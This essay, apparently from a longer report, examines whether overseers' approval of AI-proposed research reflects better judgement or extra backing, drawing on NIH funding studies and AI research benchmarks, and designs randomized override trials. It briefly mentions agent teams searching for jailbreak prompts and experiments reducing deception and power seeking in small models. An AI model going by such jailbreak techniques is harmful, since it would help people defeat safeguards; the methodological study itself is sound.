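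Stimulus projects tended to start later in the year, which gave them less time to publish and collect citations. To check whether this explained the gap, Park and colleagues looked only at projects that started between May and September 2009. Among these, the stimulus projects' impact was still 14% to 19% lower, so their later start did not explain the gap.

However, the gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues accounted for characteristics such as team size, project length, and the investigators' and institution's earlier grants. They suggest that the NIH uses such characteristics as clues to quality, and that its judgement may add little beyond them. An overseer who approved proposals mainly because they came from large, well-funded teams would produce a similar pattern.

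Another explanation is possible because some of these characteristics partly result from the grant. Park and colleagues measured team size by counting the different authors on a project's papers, so a project that published more would tend to have a larger team. A project's length is a form of backing, since a grant that ends within two years gives researchers less time to recover from a failure. If the stimulus projects did worse because they were shorter and employed fewer people, accounting for length and team size would also make the gap disappear. In that case, the original 13.8% would partly reflect unequal backing and would overstate how well the NIH had chosen.

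The NIH's heart, lung and blood institute gave some grants more backing than others. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants funded through the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of its stimulus grants with 458 regular ones from the same year. The typical stimulus grant was worth $1.03 million over 3.0 years, while the typical regular grant was worth $1.87 million over 4.9 years.

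By May 2014 the stimulus grants had produced about 6 papers each and the regular grants about 8.5. The regular grants' lead in funding was proportionally larger than their lead in papers. After adjusting citations for each paper's subject, type and year, Danthi and colleagues found that the two groups had a similar median impact per million dollars, 2.15 for the stimulus grants and 2.03 for the regular ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, since grants within each group varied widely. The middle half of the stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68.

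Impact per dollar suggests that the institute's first choices were not clearly better, although a lab that looked only at papers per grant would think they were. Dividing by cost can make small projects look better, however, if the first million dollars buys more than the second. We also can't tell from either measure how the stimulus proposals would have done with 4.9 years and $1.87 million.

They also weren't typical of the proposals the institute had rejected. NIH review scores are percentiles, and lower is better. According to the published rules of the institute (NHLBI), the stimulus money went to R01 proposals between the 15.1 and 25th percentiles that could make significant advances with a two-year grant. Early-career scientists could qualify with scores up to the 35th percentile. The institute had therefore picked near misses that were suited to quick work.

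In both studies, the proposals the NIH first passed over were at most modestly worse than its regular choices. Estimates range from no difference to 19% less impact, and the higher figures are open to dispute. By comparison, the Dutch applicants who narrowly won received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost, with no measurable difference in merit.

The stimulus also paid for first-stage grants to 19 small health companies that the NIH had turned down. Another 479 companies had won grants from the same calls through the regular budget. Within four years, 17% of the regular winners and 11% of the stimulus companies (two of the 19) had attracted venture capital. One more stimulus company would have raised the 11% to 16%. None of the 19 was sold or went public in that time.

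Their patents show a different pattern. Before the grants, the regular companies' patents averaged 2.7 citations and the stimulus companies' only 0.36. Afterwards, the stimulus companies' new patents received more than twice as many citations as the regular companies'. The NIH seems to have chosen companies with better past records, but those companies didn't go on to produce more influential patents. However, only seven of the 19 filed any patents after the grant, and a single much-cited patent could account for the reversal.

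In a smaller matched sample, 55% of the regular companies later won a larger second-stage grant, compared with 12% of the stimulus companies. The NIH also awarded the second-stage grants, so the gap may partly reflect the agency's unchanged preferences, and not only the quality of its first decisions. An AI lab would have the same problem if it judged its overseer's approvals by whether the overseer later renewed them.

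### Ranking the winners

If every project in a comparison was approved, approval can't explain why some succeeded more than others. Some researchers have therefore compared only funded grants, asking whether those that reviewers liked best produced the best research.

Across about 137,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, a score 10 percentile points worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers on average. These differences remained after accounting for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, experience and institution, so reviewers seem to have learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV. Reviewers were especially good at identifying the grants that led to the most highly cited papers.

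But the NIH can now afford to fund few proposals outside the best 20%, so reviewers' ability to rank proposals within that range matters most. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined the 102,740 grants in these data that had scored at the 20th percentile or better. They divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half and tested how well the score predicted which half a grant was in.

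Their measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better review score than one picked at random from the less-cited half, with a tie counting as 0.5. Perfect reviewers would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. The NIH's reviewers scored 0.54. The percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations at all.

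These findings can both be true because individual grants vary far more than the average difference between scores. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, each percentile point corresponded to a difference of about 10 citations, so grants at the 5th percentile would on average receive nearly 100 more than grants at the 15th. Across all 137,000 grants, the average was 291 citations and the standard deviation was 574. Following the scores would therefore help a funder choosing thousands of projects a good deal, but would give almost no benefit to someone choosing between two good proposals.

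Even if an overseer who approves perhaps 20 projects a year is as good at choosing them as an NIH panel, the advantage will be too small to see among so few projects. A large gap in success between 20 approved and 20 rejected proposals would therefore be better evidence that the approved projects got more backing than that the overseer has exceptional judgement.

Even funded grants don't all get the same backing. Fang and colleagues note that when the NIH funds a proposal whose score missed the cutoff, it often does so late in the year and with a reduced budget. About 13% of the R01s funded from 2003 to 2007 had missed the cutoff. Among 6,873 NIH grants, those with better scores had larger budgets and produced a somewhat larger number of highly cited papers, but no more of them per million dollars. Some of the scores' apparent ability to predict success may therefore be a smaller approval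 effect, in which proposals with better scores get more money than other funded proposals.

### Clear rejections

We can learn little from these comparisons about proposals that reviewers disliked. For most of the period the NIH data cover, reviewers turned down about 40% to 50% of applications without discussing them in a full meeting. These proposals were far below the funding line, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's stimulus rules excluded them, and they don't appear among funded grants. Park and colleagues wanted to use all applicants' review scores, but the NIH doesn't publish them.

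The relationship between scores and results was steepest among the best-scored grants and flattened out further down. So although a score 10 percentile points worse went with 15% fewer citations, we can't assume that one 40 points worse would go with almost 50% fewer. Among the few grants that the NIH had funded with scores worse than the 50th percentile, about 1% of the total, results even improved as scores got worse. NIH staff had made an exception for each of these grants, presumably because they saw promise in it, so they are weak evidence about the thousands of similarly scored proposals that weren't funded.

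The approval effect could also be very different for clear rejections than for proposals near the funding line. A proposal with a fatal flaw will almost always fail even with money, so backing it would add little. A proposal that reviewers disliked because it was strange or badly explained might gain more from a skilled colleague's help than a polished proposal near the line would. Suppose that backing raises the success rate of flawed proposals from 0% to 2% and that of strange ones from 5% to 40%. If 80% of clear rejections are flawed and 20% are strange, the average effect is 8.6 percentage points. With equal numbers of each, it is 18.5 points. A lab can't learn which mixture it has from studies of proposals near the funding line.

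### What an AI lab can take from this

The evidence on selection probably applies best to AI research. Experts on NIH panels read detailed proposals in their own field and could still barely rank the good ones. Overseers of AI research make a similar judgement, often faster and about less familiar ideas, so the competent proposals they choose are unlikely to be much better than the ones they turn down. Their one advantage over a panel is that they know their own lab and may see that a proposal won't run on its equipment.

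The small effect of narrowly winning a grant on scientists' papers is a worse guide to what happens in an AI lab. A scientist who loses one grant can apply to another funder, but an AI's proposal usually has only one lab to go to. NIH reviewers also don't join the projects they approve, whereas an overseer may spend months helping with one. Both differences suggest that approval would affect the work itself more in an AI lab than it did among the Dutch and American scientists. Spare computing power would reduce the effect, because an agent could use it to run a small version of a rejected idea, which a biologist without a grant could not do.

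Approval of people also differs from approval of projects. Much of the Dutch effect built up over years as early winners kept applying for grants and many early losers stopped. An AI system doesn't get discouraged, but its developer might train it to predict what overseers will approve. Much as those researchers stopped applying, it would then stop proposing the kinds of project overseers had rejected, even if the rejected projects had scored just below the cutoff.

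Overseers may be most useful for rejecting bad proposals, the skill that the funding studies measure least. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound proposal from one with serious flaws. Because an NIH application takes so much work, scientists seldom submit an idea they haven't thought through, but an AI can produce dozens of proposals in a day. In the diamond laboratory, some of the 75 rejected proposals had faulty logic or repeated known results. If most of an AI's rejected proposals are like that, the selection difference could be much larger than it is between the NIH's first choices and its near misses.

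## What do studies show when AI and human research ideas get equal backing?

Researchers have given AI and human ideas similar time, resources and grading, and found no clear difference in the quality of the finished work. These studies don't compare the proposals an overseer approved with those the same overseer rejected, and nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of the approval effect in a working AI research programme.

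Two programmes run by AI agents come close. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes Research City, where agents compete for grants without human involvement between the call for proposals and the first project reports. A panel of AI judges scored about 150 proposals and funded a few dozen. Only the winners became projects, so comparing them with the losers would run into the problem of missing outcomes described earlier. The diamond laboratory of Mansouri and colleagues accepted only one proposal. Its rejections influenced what the agents proposed next, so the accepted and rejected proposals aren't two independent groups. After the manager agent ruled out the overused ideas, nine new proposals covered seven directions that no earlier proposal had explored.

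### Scores before and after the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for improving language models' answers by changing the models' instructions. An AI agent wrote 24 of the ideas and human experts wrote 19. The researchers chose topics they knew but were assigned ideas at random, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their idea.

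Each researcher had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Then 58 other researchers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code. Experts in an earlier study had scored written proposals for the same ideas.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, as finished papers | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, as finished papers |
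|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished papers. Their overall score fell by almost 2 points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, and their larger fall was statistically significant on every measure. The final difference between the two groups was not significant when each idea got a single average score. The human ideas appear significantly better on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of one paper are weak evidence about ideas in general.

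The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI's proposals relative to the human ones, but not that the human ideas were better. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 meant a paper wasn't good enough for a major AI conference.

Random assignment didn't make the backing exactly equal. People assigned human ideas worked for 113 hours on average and people assigned AI ideas for 94, which may have helped the human ideas. But those assigned AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas about equally closely, and gave their code the same average score.

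Si and colleagues think the scores fell mainly because reviewers of finished papers had more to judge. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the experiments would work, while reviewers of finished papers could see whether they had, and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs.

Money explains a small part of the fall. One AI proposal impressed reviewers with its plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer called this a weakness. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out these six doesn't change the conclusions, but they show that equal budgets favour ideas that are cheap to test. An overseer with the money to pay the native speakers might have had good reason to approve that proposal.

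Overseers have to judge proposals before the work is done, and in this study proposal scores barely predicted final ones. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was done was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to become less exciting papers, with a correlation of −0.32.

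These correlations give a rough estimate of the selection difference. Suppose an overseer approves the higher-scoring half of the proposals, and every proposal then gets full backing. If the scores follow a bell curve, the approved half will finish ahead of the rejected half, on average, by about 1.6 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations of the final score. The approved half would lead by about a quarter of a standard deviation for the human ideas and finish slightly behind for the AI ideas.

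With so few ideas, the true correlations could plausibly lie between −0.3 and 0.6 for the human ideas and between −0.5 and 0.3 for the AI ones. Disagreement among reviewers also pushes the measured correlations towards zero. Still, the result fits the evidence from the National Institutes of Health, whose reviewers could barely rank good proposals.

The comparison between AI and human ideas is now mostly of historical interest because the AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The difficulty of judging a proposal on paper may have changed less, since it affected the human ideas too.

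### Newer models and equal computing budgets

More recent experiments give AI systems and people the same problem and compare how far each gets. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models design experiments and learn from the results. The same coding agent implemented every model's experiments so that coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a standard AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

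The best model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the human experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison was demanding because the human score on each of the eight tasks was the best attempt from at least two experts. Running the model also cost about a thirtieth as much as paying an expert.

The leading models' advantage in computing efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before, but their advantage in final score has kept doubling about every 15 months. A lab that compared its overseer's projects with its AI's could get equally different impressions depending on which of two reasonable measures it used.

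TasteVal covers decisions made after someone has chosen the problem, so it can't show whether an AI would have chosen a better one. It is still relevant to the size of the approval effect. A model that needs less computing power to get a result will lose less when its proposal has to run on whatever computing power is left over. But it may also make better use of a full budget, so the gap between backed and unbacked projects may not shrink.

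### Starting from a human idea or the AI's own

Chen and colleagues' experiment on reducing faults in small language models more closely resembles the choice an overseer makes. With the same budget and automatic scoring, the 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

The starting ideas may still have differed in quality, because the human ideas could lose influence during the runs. Agents had instructions to implement the human idea faithfully before trying to improve it. They could combine it with other ideas, and could abandon it if a different approach clearly did better after a fair trial. Agents in both groups also read a survey of published methods, so even those without a human starting idea were building on human research.

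A follow-up test suggests that the starting direction can quickly stop mattering. Teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Some teams began with no human idea, some with one shared idea, and some with a different human idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but that advantage was gone within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team then settled into a narrow range. The teams without human ideas finished highest, though not by a clear margin.

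The benefit of a good starting idea could easily go undetected in such a search. If an agent tries 150 methods and only the first ten follow a human idea, those ten will raise the expected best score by only about 0.06 standard deviations, even if they score half a standard deviation higher on average than the rest. The real agents learned from earlier attempts, so a good start could have helped them more, or they could have found the same improvements without it.

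Sometimes the agents and the humans had much the same idea. For example, the best human proposal and the best AI method for reducing deception both involved training a model on its own honest answers so that it would keep to them under pressure.

The experiment suggests that an agent free to search widely on a well-defined task may not need a person to choose its starting point, but it does not show that AI and human ideas are equally good. The finding might not hold for a project in which a team commits to one idea for six months, because a wrong choice does much more harm when nobody can replace it after half an hour of training.

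Chen and colleagues also ran two extra searches with something like an overseer, an AI judge that let a method go ahead only if it rated the method surprising enough. The training budget for each method stayed the same. The filtered searches matched or beat the ordinary ones on the main score. In a separate test using adversarial conversations with the trained models, the filtered search's winning method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing flattery.

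This result is only suggestive, because there was one filtered search for each fault. But this kind of evidence is useful for judging an approval rule, because it compares everything the lab produces with and without the rule.

### One attempt against 150

In the same study, AI agents competed directly with human researchers and won easily. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, wrote 30 ideas for reducing seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

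The agents would probably have won even if their ideas had been no better than the human ones. They had about 150 scored attempts at each fault, compared with roughly four human ideas. If every attempt and human idea were equally likely to be the best, the best one would come from the agents about 97% of the time for a given fault, and about 82% of the time for all seven.

This calculation leaves out another advantage the agents had over the humans, which was that they could learn from each attempt. Chen and colleagues see the contest as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that people can't match, and they too don't treat it as a direct comparison.

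This time only the AI had backing, so the final scores can't show whose ideas were better. A fair comparison would either let the researchers test and revise their ideas 150 times or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts, made before the agents had seen any scores.

### Graders with their own answer

Automatic scoring works only if a benchmark measures what the research is meant to achieve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looked at more open-ended work, which was judged by people who had just answered the same question themselves. The study used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for.

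An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each of two papers, but not the papers themselves. It had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agent's work on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in much the same way.

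The authors had worked on their papers for months and used far more computing power than the agents, so the two sides didn't have equal backing. More backing might not have helped the agents, though, because they used less than half of the $3,000, and the authors objected mainly to the agents' choice of data and experiments.

The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on the more ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

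This should make a lab cautious about the record of an AI working alone on its rejected proposals. The AI might drop a good idea after a poor test, and the idea would count as a failure. If the overseer had approved it, an experienced colleague might have insisted on a better test. An AI's weakness at carrying out research can make its judgement of ideas look worse than it is.

Authors grading work on a question they have spent months studying can notice mistakes that an ordinary reviewer would miss in a few hours. But they may mark down an approach because it isn't the one they chose, and these graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews.

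An overseer who grades a proposal they once rejected is in a similar position, because its success would suggest they were wrong. They may still understand the work best.

Some evidence suggests that bias didn't decide the verdict here. The agents could use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the authors, but usually gave a milder "weak reject". This evidence is weak because both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdict. One outside AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

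Blind reviewers have rated AI-written research more favourably in at least one case. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system wrote three papers for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 meant a weak accept, and ranked in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if its creators hadn't withdrawn it as planned.

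The two results don't conflict. Workshops usually have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, and the reviewers at this one had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's. The verdicts could differ because of the papers, the standards or the graders, and these studies can't separate those causes.

Blind review removes one source of bias by hiding who wrote a paper, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers are experts or that their decisions are consistent. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and according to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Blind review also doesn't reveal how many earlier attempts a developer made, so a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

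### Agreement with experts

Carrying out every proposal is expensive, so some researchers test an AI's judgement by checking whether it prefers the same proposals as experts. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their ratings. The finished test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model scores a point each time it prefers the one the researchers preferred.

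The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although those two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of this gap may come from how the test works. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the AI also had too little opportunity to think or look things up. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

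Even a perfectly run version of this test couldn't show that an overruled AI was right, because it counts every disagreement with the experts as a mistake. Let h be the probability that the experts prefer the better proposal and m the probability that the AI does. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree with probability

hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

The first term covers the pairs that both get right and the second covers those that both get wrong. If the AI agrees with the experts 60% of the time, its own accuracy depends on theirs:

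| How often the experts are right | How often the AI is right |
|---|---|
| 60% | 100% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 63% |

In the first two rows, the AI is a better judge than the experts whose opinions determine its score. If the experts were right only 60% of the time, a perfect AI would score 60%, and training it to score higher would make its judgement worse.

The researchers' agreement doesn't show which row is correct. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, 77% agreement would imply that each was right about 87% of the time, and that the AI was right about 64% of the time. But people trained in the same field can share a mistaken assumption that leads them to agree on the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues worry about systematic mistakes of this kind in alignment research.

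*TASTE* also leaves out many cases where an overseer might wrongly overrule an AI. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. This makes sense for a test that needs reliable answers, but before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%, barely better than chance. An overseer who decides alone after a quick reading may make a choice that the next overseer would reverse.

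Other tests compare an AI's ideas with research that people later published. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gives agents the literature behind a paper and measures how closely their ideas match the paper's. The best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, and all ideas averaged 0.15. The agents were much better at finding the general problem than at matching the paper's motivation or method.

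This test is a reasonable measure of how closely an AI can imitate human researchers, but published papers mostly come from ideas that somebody chose to back. An AI would lose marks for proposing a good idea that nobody had funded, because that idea wouldn't be among the papers. Past approval therefore affects the standard used to judge the AI.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tries to answer this objection. It finds that the AI proposals with no match in published research are also those reviewers think least likely to succeed, and concludes that they are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be true, but the conclusion relies on reviewers' expectations, which themselves need testing. In the study by Si and colleagues, such expectations had almost no relation to the results.

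Examples in *IdeaTaste* also show how uncertain these ratings can be. One real paper from 2026 received an overall rating of 25 and was guessed to be AI-written, while a proposal by Claude Haiku 4.5 received 75 and was guessed to come from a human paper.

### Predictions scored on results

If a test is scored by experimental results instead of expert opinion, an AI can gain points by correctly disagreeing with the experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, tests whether models can predict which of two competing research ideas worked better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing, even when an agent looked up related papers for them.

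Later work suggests that training helps models forecast which research ideas will succeed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models on a large set of comparisons between ideas and found that small trained models could match or beat much larger general ones. It did not test how well these forecasts would help a lab choose which ideas to pursue.

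Approval still affects outcome scores somewhat, because people chose which ideas to develop and publish. Researchers may also spend more time improving their own method than the methods they compare it with. A model trained on such results could learn which kinds of ideas tend to receive the most work. The later study used records from public leaderboards, which can contain errors. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished projects, which avoids the risk that a model has already read the answer.

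The choice of outcome also matters. *TastyBench* asks models to rank 38 papers on training language models and compares the rankings with how quickly the papers gathered citations. Its starting pool included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it can't show whether a model would recognise a good idea in a paper with fewer. Citations also partly reflect the authors' standing, as the studies of prizewinning scientists showed.

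A benchmark based on results can therefore credit an AI that disagreed with its overseer, but only if someone has tried the AI's preferred proposal with backing similar to what the overseer's choice received.

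## How can a trial give approved and rejected proposals an equal chance?

A lab can use a **random override** to find out how good its rejected proposals were, by picking some at random and giving them the same backing as approved projects. In the earlier example of 100 approved and 100 rejected proposals, 50% of the approved ones succeed and 15% of the rejected ones do, but 45% of the rejected ones would succeed with full backing. Ordinary records don't contain that 45% figure, but a random override can estimate it.

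### Before the draw

The AI and its overseer first rank the AI's proposals separately, and each estimates every proposal's chance of success. The overseer also records a reason for each rejection. The lab can then define the AI's rejected favourites precisely, for instance as the proposals in the AI's top quarter that the overseer turned down. If the lab defined them only after seeing the results, people could argue that the AI had never much liked the ones that failed.

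Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution in their experiment on faults in small language models. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before training a model, and it couldn't edit the paper afterward. This kept the agent from thinking up a better reason for the method after seeing the score.

Next, the lab removes the proposals that the overseer rejected as unsafe. A second reviewer who hasn't seen the rankings should confirm each removal and apply the same safety standard to the approved proposals.

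A computer then picks some of the remaining rejected proposals at random. It helps if someone with no stake in the result supervises. Knoke describes in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* how the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, used a physical lottery drum to award some of its grants and had its legal adviser oversee the draw.

Overseers will know that a draw is coming, and this could change their decisions. They might reject a doubtful proposal more readily if it could still go ahead. The lab can check for this by comparing approval rates before and during the trial.

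### Running the projects

The approved projects and the rejected ones picked by lot get the same computing budget, staff hours, deadline and number of attempts. The overseer's comments will already have improved many of the approved proposals, so the rejected ones should also get a critique and a rewrite before work begins.

A trial should also assign people to proposals at random, within the topics they know, as Si and colleagues did. Their researchers had to list every change they wanted to make to an idea, and Si and colleagues checked that the changes preserved the core method. A trial needs this rule because a skilled person given a weak idea may quietly replace it with a better one.

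Neither the workers nor the graders should know which projects the overseer approved. This seems feasible. In *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023), one grantee of the Volkswagen Foundation said it would be nice to find out afterwards whether the jury or the lottery had picked the project. In the study's survey of 123 grantees, 70% thought that lotteries risked selecting weaker projects, and 53% thought that winning by lot might bring less prestige. Researchers who knew that the overseer had rejected their project might have the same doubts and give up sooner.

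Overseers can't forget which proposals they approved, so they shouldn't supervise or grade projects in the trial. Excluding them also removes the special help that a good overseer gives. The trial therefore compares the ideas under ordinary competent supervision, and can't show how well the overseer would have supported them.

Before the draw, the lab also has to decide what counts as success and when to measure it. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) considers this as important to a trial as the randomisation itself. The lab should assess every project the same length of time after it starts, because an early advantage in follow-up work can grow.

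Finally, the trial has to count every project that enters it, even if the project is never finished. Of the 66 people who signed up to carry out ideas for Si and colleagues, 43 finished. Nearly all the others left for personal reasons, but one project ended because the idea was too vague, and the researchers excluded it. In a random override, such an idea should count as a failure, because spotting vagueness is part of an overseer's job.

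| What approval normally brings | How the trial equalises it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Money, computing power, staff | Equal budgets, with workers assigned by lot | Favours from colleagues outside the trial |
| Skilled attention | The same hours of expert advice | Overseers who recognise their choices and help informally |
| Patience | The same deadline and number of attempts | Workers who guess that their project was an override |
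| Generous grading | Graders who don't know what the overseer approved | Graders who can guess from the overseer's known tastes |
| Follow-up and citations | An early assessment date, the same for all | Later work by outsiders, if the lab also counts long-term results |
| Attention drawn from rivals | Staff reserved for the trial | Ideas and code that pass between projects |

The lab can test whether the secrecy worked by asking workers and graders at the end to guess which projects the overseer had approved. If they do much better than chance, some of the difference in results may come from the approval label. Follow-up by outsiders is harder to control. Once the results are public, other researchers may build on the projects the lab's leaders talk about, so approval could again affect citation counts two years later.

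### Giving some proposals better odds

A lab may not want to give a near miss the same chance as a hopeless idea. *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel, 2023) describes a scheme that the economist Adam Jaffe suggested for research grants. Reviewers sort proposals into bands, and a lottery gives high-priority proposals better odds than marginal ones and outright rejects no chance. But a random override needs to give even the lowest band some chance, or the lab can't measure what those proposals would have achieved.

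Unequal odds distort the average, because the proposals picked by lot will include too many near misses. **Inverse-probability weighting** corrects this by dividing each result by the proposal's chance of selection. A proposal with a 20% chance counts five times, once for itself and four times for similar proposals that the draw missed. The estimated success rate of the rejected proposals with full backing is

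(1/N) × Σ Yᵢ/πᵢ,

where N is the number of eligible rejected proposals, πᵢ is the chance that the draw picks proposal i, and Yᵢ is its result. The sum covers only the proposals that the draw picked. Each proposal enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then adds Yᵢ/πᵢ, so on average it adds exactly Yᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average, whatever odds the lab chose, as long as none of them is zero.

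Suppose that 25 of the 100 rejected proposals are near misses and 75 are clear rejections.

| | Near misses | Clear rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible proposals | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Chance of selection | 40% | 20% | |
| Selected | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Successes | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Weight of each result | 2.5 | 5 | |
| Weighted successes | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The unweighted success rate is 12 out of 25, or 48%, which would put the overseer's choices only 2 points ahead. The weighted rate is 45%, so the correct lead is 5 points. With just 25 projects, though, chance could easily move the estimate by nearly 20 points in either direction.

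Analysts also use this weighting on ordinary records, where they have to estimate the chances themselves. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) tests it on data with ten simulated decision makers, such as bank officers handling loan applications. With ordinary records, the weights can correct only for differences that appear in the data. In a lottery, the lab sets the chances, so the weights work even if the overseer knew things that the record leaves out.

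The estimate becomes unstable when some proposals have a very small chance of being picked. If a proposal with a 1% chance is picked and succeeds, it counts as 100 successes, as many as there are rejected proposals in the example. With a minimum chance of 10%, no result would count more than ten times.

### A second lottery

A random override shows how rejected proposals do with backing. To learn how approved proposals would do without it, the lab has to withhold backing from some of them, also chosen at random, and run those on spare resources.

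In the example, the lab learns the 45% from the first lottery, and learns from the second that approved proposals would succeed 25% of the time without backing. It can combine these figures with the ordinary record to calculate both approval effects, and the overseer's lead with and without backing. With only the first lottery, the lab would know who picked the better ideas for a full budget, but not whether the overseer was backing the proposals that benefited most from it.

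Mutz and colleagues propose a related design for the Volkswagen Foundation, a "doubly randomized preference trial". The design first assigns each proposal at random to a jury or a lottery, which then determines whether it is funded. Since some proposals that a jury would have liked get no money, researchers can compare the effect of funding when experts choose with its effect when the choice is random.

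They also note that a funder with enough money can hardly refuse its top-rated applicants for the sake of an experiment, so in practice it can randomise only the marginal ones. An AI lab has more freedom because no applicant's career depends on the AI's proposals, but it still risks losing research. In the example, withholding backing from 20 approved projects would lose 5 successes on average, although giving that backing to 20 rejected proposals would add 6.

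### How many projects a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80% power at 5% significance. This means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To tell a success rate p₁ from another rate p₂, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. To tell 50% from 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 projects per group. Telling 50% from 30% takes 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90.

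The approval effect is much easier to detect than the overseer's skill. In the example, rejected proposals succeed 45% of the time with backing and 15% without. A lab could detect that difference with about 33 projects per group. So it could learn from a small trial that most of the recorded gap came from backing, long before it could tell whether its overseer or its AI had the better ideas.

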